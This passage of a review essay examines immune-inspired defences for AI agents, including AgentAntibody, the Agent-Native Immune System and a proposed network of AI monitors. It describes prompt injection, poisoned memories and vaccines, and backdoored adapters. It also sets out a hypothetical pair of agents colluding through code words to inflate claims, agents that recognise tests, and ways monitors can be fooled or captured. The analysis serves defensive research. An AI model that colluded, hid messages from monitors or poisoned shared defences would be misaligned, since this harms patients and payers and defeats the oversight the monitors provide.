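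AgentAntibody learned quickly. Averaged over the three benchmarks, 35.0% of the first five attacks in a series succeeded, but only 6.1% of all 80 did, which implies a rate of about 4% after the fifth attack. By the end, the library held an average of only 2.44 antibodies, so the system was reusing general descriptions and not simply collecting examples. Results varied between models. With Gemini-3.1-Flash on AgentDyn, 12% of the last 50 attacks still succeeded.

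Weng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. When the system stored the exact text of past attacks instead of the three-part descriptions, every attack on LatentBoundaryBench succeeded. When it abandoned the whole task after a match, the share of tasks completed on that benchmark fell from 99% to 21%. When it could create antibodies but not revise them, the attack success rate on AgentDyn rose from 11.7% to 18.7%.

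The attacks came from fixed lists, and no attacker adapted to the defence. A real attacker could send many versions of an email and keep the one that works, or phrase a request so that an exception seems to apply. The attacker could also try to manipulate the language model that describes and compares passages, since that model also reads the attacker's text.

The feedback was also more reliable than a real user's would be. The benchmark identified successful attacks, up to ten for each simulated agent, whereas a user may never notice that the agent sent a document to the wrong person. When its library is empty, the system usually has to let an attack succeed before it can learn, and at the hospital that first attack could expose a patient's records.

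Weng and colleagues therefore also tested a "vaccine" of antibodies written in advance. Three experienced users of AI agents, who had not seen the attacks, each wrote three antibodies for each agent. This reduced attack success to 2.0% after 80 attacks, but somewhat impaired ordinary work.

### The Agent-Native Immune System

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose a more ambitious design in which an agent monitors its own reasoning, memory and use of tools. It has six layers:

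- **L0, hardware trust root:** chips that give each agent an identity and attest to its software.
- **L1, barrier immunity:** isolation and input checks that apply before the agent starts to reason, comparable to skin.
- **L2, innate defence:** fixed rules and known attack patterns, which the agent can check quickly.
- **L3, adaptive defence:** new countermeasures against attacks the agent hasn't met before.
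- **L4, ecological governance:** checks on messages and trust between agents.
- **L5, collective immunity:** sharing of countermeasures between agents.

The antigen is an input or internal state that matches an attack pattern, such as a poisoned memory or a misleading description of a tool. Countermeasures called vaccines act as antibodies, and the agent keeps them in an immune memory. A vaccine can allow, block or quarantine an input or state, or raise an alert.

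Some vaccines are rules or prompts, which people can read and remove easily. Others change the model's internal calculations. A steering vector, for example, is a list of numbers s that the software obtains by comparing the model's activations on harmful and benign prompts. While the model runs, the software adds the vector to the activations h of one layer:

```
h ← h + α·s
```

The number α sets how strong the effect is. Shen and colleagues also suggest using adapters as vaccines. They expect both types to resist attacks that talk a model out of following written rules, but people will find it harder to see what such a vaccine does.

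To avoid blocking legitimate work, a "Thymus Simulator" tests each candidate vaccine on a collection of benign actions. The autoimmunity rate is the share of these actions that the vaccine blocks. A candidate passes only if this rate is below a limit, typically 1% to 5%, and the agent's reasoning stays about as consistent with its goal as before.

The published algorithm tests a proposed countermeasure, then turns it into a vaccine, such as an adapter, that changes the model. It sends this vaccine to other agents without testing it first. The vaccine may behave differently from the countermeasure that passed, so it needs its own test before other agents load it.

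Shen and colleagues call their work a conceptual framework and say that experiments to validate it are under way. They have not run large-scale tests of its autoimmunity rate, its response time or how long attackers would need to find a way around a vaccine. They also warn that constant self-monitoring may be too slow for some uses.

### What a low autoimmunity rate means in practice

Agents can take so many actions that even a vaccine within the 1% to 5% limit could block many legitimate ones. If the hospital's agent takes 10,000 legitimate actions a day, a vaccine at the limit would stop 100 to 500 of them. If the agent also faced ten attacks a day and the vaccine caught them all, staff would have to deal with 10 to 50 false alarms for every real attack.

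Using several vaccines together could make this worse. If 20 vaccines each block a different 1% of legitimate actions, together they block 20%. Shen and colleagues therefore require adapters used together to stay below the limit as a group.

A short test can't establish that a vaccine has a very low rate of wrongly blocked actions. A vaccine that wrongly blocks 1% of actions has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests without an error. To establish a rate below 0.01%, or less than one wrongly blocked action a day, the hospital would need around 30,000 tests without an error. The test actions also have to resemble what the agent will do next month. LISYS had the same problem with new but legitimate connections.

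The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A request for confirmation may take a doctor ten seconds, while a blocked drug order could harm a patient. AgentAntibody's targeted responses help limit this harm but don't eliminate it. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, when nobody was attacking, agents completed 53.3% of tasks without the vaccine, the same as with no defence, and 42.5% with it. This comparison involved only 45 tasks, but it suggests that protection against unfamiliar attacks can interfere with legitimate work.

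### Poisoned memories and signed vaccines

An immune memory is a file or database, so anyone who can change it can weaken the defence. In AgentAntibody, an intruder could add an exception that always applies, so G would always be 0 and the antibody would never match. In MAAG, the intruder could store hidden states from their own attacks as "benign". MAAG compares a new prompt only with the most similar stored states, so a few well-chosen entries might be enough to weaken the defence.

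An attacker may be able to corrupt MAAG's memory without breaking into the storage. If both of MAAG's language models mistake an attack for benign input, the system could store it with that label and become more likely to accept the next one. MAAG holds new entries in a short-term memory before it uses them, but a wrong label that looks convincing could still get through. Shen and colleagues cite an attack on an agent's ordinary memory in which three crafted records hijacked its choice of tools more than 70% of the time.

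An attacker could also exploit vaccine sharing by forging a vaccine that blocks a security tool or steers a model towards her instructions, and many agents might load it. Shen and colleagues therefore require a signature backed by the sender's hardware. Each vaccine also carries a version number, a timestamp and an expiry date. Before loading a vaccine, the receiving agent checks that the signature comes from an agent whose software has passed attestation.

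The available checks cover different risks:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAntibody's validator | An update that doesn't fit the user's feedback, depends on one incident's details or fails when replayed | False feedback, later edits to the library and harm to other legitimate actions |
| Hardware-backed signature on a vaccine | A forged sender, or a change made after signing | A harmful vaccine from an approved sender |
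| Test on benign behaviour | A vaccine that often blocks the tested actions | Harm outside the test, including a hidden trigger |
| Signed log of changes to the memory, with outside witnesses | Edited, deleted or rolled-back entries | A mistake that was already in the entry when the system logged it |

The validator's main weakness is that it relies on the user's feedback. If someone takes over the user's account and marks a blocked attack as legitimate, the validator will check that the antibody has become narrower, and the attacker's change meets that requirement. The validator also replays only the incident that led to the update, so it could approve an antibody that handles that incident correctly but blocks many other legitimate actions.

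A signed vaccine can be harmful even if nobody stole a key. If an attacker poisons the memory of another hospital's agent, that agent may produce a harmful vaccine. The agent's program and settings are unchanged, so it still passes attestation and can give the vaccine a valid signature. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that agents may distribute malicious vaccines, but in their protocol the receiver checks the signature first and audits the vaccine's effects only after deployment. The receiving hospital would be safer if it tested each vaccine on its own benign actions before loading it, though this test could miss a backdoor in an adapter.

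These defences also complicate the hospital's other records. Test-Time Immunization changes an adapter while the model is in use, so a hash recorded at approval soon stops matching. The hospital would have to log each new version of the adapter with the examples that caused the update, and include the adapter's hash in every inference record. Otherwise an investigator couldn't tell normal learning from tampering. A library of antibodies needs the same logging, because changes to it may lead an agent to refuse an action in June that it allowed in May.

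### Whether the biology adds anything

Critics can describe all of these systems without mentioning immunity. MAAG finds similar examples and uses two language models to make a further judgement. Test-Time Immunization fine-tunes a model on attacks it has detected, and Yu and colleagues themselves classify it as test-time learning. AgentAntibody retrieves written rules and edits them after feedback. The Thymus Simulator measures false positives, as software testers would for any new filter. None of the four uses the random detectors of negative selection, the most distinctively immunological and most criticised part of the older work.

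The names can also make these defences sound better tested than they are. The body's immune system has evolved against changing germs for hundreds of millions of years. AgentAntibody was tested against 720 attacks per model, drawn from fixed lists, and the Agent-Native Immune System hasn't yet been tested at large scale.

Supporters can point to RAILS, an algorithm that biologists helped develop. It protects image classifiers and other neural networks against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead them. According to the University of Michigan (2022), the team studied how B cells with fluorescent markers responded to an antigen in tissue from genetically modified mice, then built a model of the immune system. RAILS identifies misleading inputs by imitating how the B cells copied themselves and tried to match their receptors to the antigen. In *Immuno-mimetic Deep Neural Networks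 (Immuno-Net)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) also present RAILS as a computer emulation of adaptive immunity. Biology supplied the procedure as well as the name, although the procedure resembles a genetic algorithm, as clonal selection does.

A faithful copy of the immune system may also be the wrong goal. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010) argue that such algorithms borrow the key properties of a natural system and are not meant to simulate it. By that standard, immunity can be a useful source of design ideas, such as testing a defence on healthy behaviour before release, remembering the structure of an attack as well as its exact form, and responding only where the threat is. AgentAntibody's tests support the last two ideas, because the system did much worse when it stored exact text or abandoned whole tasks.

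Those tests show that the ideas work, but an engineer could have reached them without studying the immune system. To find out whether the immune design itself helps, researchers would have to compare it with an ordinary learning system that receives the same examples and feedback. AgentAntibody, MAAG and Test-Time Immunization were mainly compared with defences that don't keep learning from attacks during use, so their results are better evidence for the value of continued learning than for the value of imitating an immune system.

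## Proposals for an immune system across many AI systems

Most immune-inspired defences protect a single model or agent, although the Agent-Native Immune System would also share vaccines between agents. But the hospital's agents will deal with other organisations' agents. Suppose the hospital's billing agent and an insurer's claims-assessment agent agree to inflate every claim by 20% and split the extra money. If they use code words, each message may look ordinary to anyone who checks the logs.

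Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, wants AI systems to monitor each other for such behaviour. In *About a defensive-AI network to protect AIs*, Okajima and Yamakawa (2024) proposed fitting each system that contains AI with a device that can monitor it and intervene. Yamakawa's current proposal, the AI Immune System, would cover whole societies of agents. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026), a group he chairs within Japan's AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), leads the project.

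### Why people may be too slow

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* argues that people can't keep pace with interacting AI agents. In its hypothetical example, an error spreads through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice after ten minutes and can act only after thirty. It also cites a real case, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had tens of thousands of agents within a week. Attackers planted hidden instructions, manipulated reputations and exploited database flaws faster than the operators could respond.

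Moltbook shows that people can't read everything agents write. It is weaker evidence that people need AI monitors, because the operators could have fixed the database before opening the site and limited how often agents could post.

The Chapter also argues that people can no longer set reliable standards for AI. Much of its evidence is tests that models have outgrown, such as Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose from single digits to about 50% in under a year. But outdated knowledge tests are weak evidence about whether people can define unacceptable conduct; the hospital, for example, can still forbid its agents to delete scans. The Chapter's stronger point is that models often recognise tests and behave differently in them, though an agent might also recognise an AI monitor.

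Both arguments draw on the work of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can fully explain, predict or control sufficiently advanced AI. Yamakawa accepts this, but says some of Yampolskiy's arguments depend on the limits of human speed and understanding, which would not apply to an AI monitor. Other problems, including undetectable backdoors, remain whether humans or AI do the monitoring. The proposed system therefore relies mainly on detecting bad behaviour after it has begun.

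### How the system would work

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes four layers:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Edge Sensors | Watch agents' behaviour logs and their use of computing resources |
| Local Guardians | Combine these signals, and isolate or slow down a suspicious program |
| Regional Hubs | Decide jointly about threats that need wider judgement |
| Global Nervous Net | Combine threat patterns from around the world and update policies |

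In the billing example, the system might work like this:

1. An edge sensor turns the billing agent's behaviour into a long list of numbers and compares it with the agent's normal pattern. An unusual exchange with the insurer's agent raises an alarm.
2. Another program checks the agent's lineage, meaning where its code came from and how it has changed.
3. A local guardian restricts the agent.
4. Because a second organisation is involved, the case goes to a regional hub, where monitors vote using a protocol called Lightning BFT. The designers want it to reach agreement among thousands of monitors in 1–3 seconds, even if attackers control some of them.
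5. The global layer passes the pattern on to other regions.

Responses would become stricter as the threat grew, from dialogue with the agent to restriction, isolation and finally human judgement. The design also includes programs that would automatically flag violations of international agreements.

The whole process should take 15 to 30 seconds, which may still be too slow for the Chapter's example of an error that reaches 50 systems in 30 seconds. If the error spreads at a steady doubling rate, it reaches about seven systems after 15 seconds and all 50 after 30. At a panel in July 2025, speakers also discussed a simpler reflex that would shut a system down within ten seconds, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*.

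All these times are design goals. The Chapter's overview gives no measured response times, detection rates or false-alarm rates for any layer. Its roadmap also puts the fastest responses years away:

| Period | What the system would do by itself |
|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Detect threats and recommend responses, while people make the decisions |
| 2027–2032 | Deal with known threats, while people stay involved in new ones |
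| 2032–2035 | Operate almost without people |

On this schedule, people would still be involved in responding to new kinds of attack until about 2032. If the Chapter is right about how fast people can respond, those responses would often come too late.

### The Detection Challenge

The first practical test was a public contest that ran from 1 April to 31 May 2026, with $3,000 in prizes. The contest overview describes conversations between AI agents in insurance assessments. These range from open collusion to code words, with cartels as an optional final stage. Some of the coordination is harmless, so contestants can't simply flag every agreement between agents.

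The contest task was simpler than the full design suggests, according to rules published by the data-science company bitgrit. Contestants trained a program on conversations labelled harmful or harmless, then used it to label others. They could use open models but not commercial ones such as GPT or Claude, and the program had to fit on one modest GPU.

A high score would show that a small model can recognise the kinds of harmful conversation in the dataset, but it would be weak evidence that the edge sensors can notice new threats. The contestants learned from labelled examples of harm, while the sensors are supposed to compare agents with their normal behaviour. The contest also didn't test response speed, voting, isolation or lineage records.

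The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System* (2026) gave 30 June as the provisional date for announcing the contest's winners. The organisers do not appear to have published any results since. Outsiders would find it hard to check a result, because contestants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and delete the data afterwards.

### Whether many monitors are hard to deceive

The Chapter's main answer to a clever agent is that it might deceive one monitor, but deceiving all of them becomes exponentially harder as their number grows. Suppose five monitors watch the billing agent and each misses 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the same attack is

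```
0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032
```

or 0.032%. A sixth monitor would cut this to 0.0064%.

If all the monitors use the same base model, and a flaw in that model makes them all miss the same 10% of attacks, the joint miss rate can't fall below 10%, even with a thousand monitors. It could rise well above 10%, because an attacker who finds the flaw will use it every time.

Yamakawa has acknowledged that the benefit depends on how independently the monitors detect things, but the Chapter's longer case for the system omits this condition. The condition may be hard to meet because many agents run on a few base models, and even models from different developers may share poisoned training data.

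Monitors can also lose their independence by talking to each other. At the July 2025 event, the AI safety researcher Yusuke Hayashi described simulations in which language models with conflicting opinions tended to neutralise each other's views in conversation. Four monitors that had missed the fraud might persuade a fifth that had noticed it to withdraw its alarm. The network could reduce this risk by making each monitor publish a commitment to its verdict before it sees the others'.

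Using different kinds of evidence would help more than adding similar monitors. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) draws on immunology and cybersecurity to argue for "strategic diversity", which means checking a model with different methods from those used to align it. The paper compares using the same methods for both to a health inspector who checks a room under the same ceiling light the cleaner used, and so misses the insects that hide under the sofas when the light is on.

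The paper is about testing individual models and contains no experiments, but the argument applies equally to monitors. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that a message can be plausible in itself and still serve a hidden goal. Code words might fool every monitor that reads the agents' messages, but a program that compares the bills with the treatments patients received would still find the extra 20%.

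Reis and La Cava also want monitors to examine a model's internal activations, which may reveal deception that doesn't show in its outputs. The hospital could do this with its own open model, but the insurer might not give outsiders that access. Reis and La Cava acknowledge that more checks take more computation and can produce more false alarms.

### How many votes to require

The 0.032% figure assumes that a single alarm is enough to trigger a response. If the monitors vote, the result depends on how many have to agree. This table assumes five independent monitors that each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate actions:

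| Alarms required | Attacks missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.032% | 4.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 0.000005% |

With a threshold of four, the group misses more attacks than any one member would alone. Lowering the threshold to one makes the group block almost one legitimate action in 20 and lets a single corrupt monitor stop any agent.

Lightning BFT is a protocol for Byzantine agreement, in which computers must reach the same decision even though some may lie or send conflicting messages. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that without signatures this is possible only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty. When messages can take an unpredictable time to arrive, the same limit applies even with signatures.

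An example with 100 monitors shows where the limit comes from. If 33 are faulty and a decision needs 67 votes, the 67 honest monitors can reach one on their own. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, so two conflicting decisions can pass only if at least one honest monitor votes for both. With 34 faulty monitors, there are only 66 honest ones. If a decision still needs 67 votes, the faulty monitors can block it by staying silent. If it needs 66, two groups that size may share only 32 members, all of them faulty, so conflicting decisions can pass.

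The monitors' independence matters here too. If an attacker has a separate 10% chance of taking over each of 100 monitors, the chance that she takes over at least 34 is less than one in ten billion. But if 40 of them run the same software, one flaw in it may let her take over that many. The Chapter's overview doesn't state how many compromised monitors Lightning BFT can tolerate.

The attack on Hugging Face also shows that a coalition can become large. METR estimated that more than half of the agents on the message board joined it. Nobody had assigned those agents to monitor each other, so a network designed for that purpose might do better.

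Even when fewer than a third of the monitors are faulty, the protocol ensures only that the honest ones agree. If a shared flaw makes the billing fraud look normal to all of them, they will agree that nothing is wrong.

### Who decides what counts as deviant

At the July 2025 panel, Kazuya Saginawa, bitgrit's chief executive, asked how a society of AI systems with different beliefs should decide what counts as a deviation. Yamakawa replied that disputes about facts should be separated from disputes about values. He expects accumulating evidence to settle the factual disputes, but he said conflicts over values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist.

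Checking whether a bill matches the treatment is a question of fact, but other decisions depend partly on values. For example, the hospital, the insurer and the patient may disagree about whether the hospital's agent may reveal a patient's diagnosis to get a claim paid sooner. Yamakawa's reply doesn't explain who would write the higher-level rules or settle such a case.

The Chapter proposes that standards should eventually emerge from interactions among AI systems, with some human input. It argues that all members of an AI society need stability and their own survival, whatever their other goals, and so have less reason to evade rules that serve those needs. It adds that digital systems can copy and share knowledge with almost no effort, which makes cooperation more attractive.

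But the two agents in the billing fraud are cooperating, and their arrangement could last for years while patients and policyholders pay for it. Agents may still compete for money, electricity and chips. The Chapter concedes that people might not accept the standards that emerge, and proposes separate work to make acceptance more likely.

It is also unclear whom the system would serve. In *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), Yamakawa describes a safe society for "diverse intelligences", including AI systems as well as people. He acknowledges that the analogy fails here, because a body's immune system clearly serves its host and an AI society has no obvious equivalent of a host. A hospital, for example, would need to know whether monitors could overrule its doctors to protect the stability of other agents.

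### False alarms and captured monitors

In a network of 10,000 agents that each take 1,000 legitimate actions a day, even a 0.01% error rate means 1,000 false alarms a day. They may come all at once, for example when a software update changes the behaviour of every billing agent on the same morning. If the network isolates those agents, others that depend on them may start behaving unusually and set off more alarms.

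The planned escalation from dialogue to isolation would limit the damage, as long as the system tries the mild responses first. But it has only 15 to 30 seconds to act, so it may isolate an agent before anyone can check whether the alarm is real.

Attackers may also target the monitors. The Chapter relies on the other monitors to notice one that misbehaves, and on the monitors having more resources than the agents they watch. That advantage should be feasible against one rogue agent but could be hard to maintain against hundreds working together. The global layer is another target, since a malicious policy update could affect every region.

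Yamakawa replies more broadly that an imperfect immune system is much better than none, just as people survive with one that sometimes fails. This is persuasive if the alternative is leaving agents unmonitored. But the hospital could also give its agents fewer permissions and use simpler detectors for particular dangers.

### Narrower versions of the idea

In *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Nouri (2025) proposes detectors specialised for particular industries. He calls for "defensive AI" as a third part of American strategy, alongside export controls and developers' safeguards. These models would learn what is normal for a system such as a power grid and respond to deviations before people notice them.

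This proposal has more practical support than a global network does, because banks already use anomaly detection to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. But a bank can later find out from the customer whether a payment was genuine, while power grid operators see few real attacks and so have less to learn from. Nouri wants public bodies and industry to test the tools, and says that the defensive models also need protection from tampering. He does not discuss how many false alarms a power grid or a hospital could tolerate.

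The security company Kaspersky uses "Cyber Immunity" for something different, a way of designing systems so that an attack on one part does little harm. IT-Online reports that, under Kaspersky's guidelines for AI agents, developers should treat the language model as untrusted from the start, rely on as few trusted components as possible, and isolate components from each other. The system should refuse any action its policy doesn't allow, and a person should confirm anything irreversible.

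Under these rules, a small program outside the model would check every request from the hospital's archive agent. The agent could read scans but could not delete one without a person's approval. This works even if nobody detects the attack and the attacker fully controls the model, as long as the small program is sound and the person checks properly. The check involves no learning and no general definition of deviance. It would not stop the billing agent from inflating a claim, because that agent is allowed to send claims. Kaspersky recommends adding monitoring for such cases.

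### What lineage records would add

If investigators found that a faulty adapter had caused the billing fraud, they could use lineage records to find the other agents that used it. The network could then isolate those agents without waiting for each one to misbehave. The records would also help reduce false alarms, since a change in behaviour just after an approved update is less suspicious than one with no recorded cause.

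They could also show how independent the monitors are. If 60 of 100 monitors descend from the same base model, the network should not count them as 60 separate opinions. It could limit each family of models to less than a third of the votes, so that a flaw shared by one family could not break the agreement by itself.

An immune system across many AI systems needs records that cover each agent's weights, adapters and memory as well as its code. Even a complete history of these components would not reveal an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email, because nobody has changed the components.

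The Chapter describes a "civil registry and trust ledger" for agents but does not say who would run it. Developers know what they released and operators know what they installed, but either may want to hide a mistake. Saginawa says that bitgrit already issues signed credentials that certify who made an AI system and that nobody has altered its content. A wider registry could combine developers' signatures, operators' records and hardware attestation, and witnesses in several countries could countersign its log. Agents and monitors should not be able to edit their own entries.

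Some owners would refuse to take part. The July 2025 panel raised the problem of systems developed abroad that outsiders can't inspect. The hospital and the insurer could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, just as browsers reject unlogged certificates. That would keep such agents out of ordinary business, but it wouldn't stop one that breaks in.
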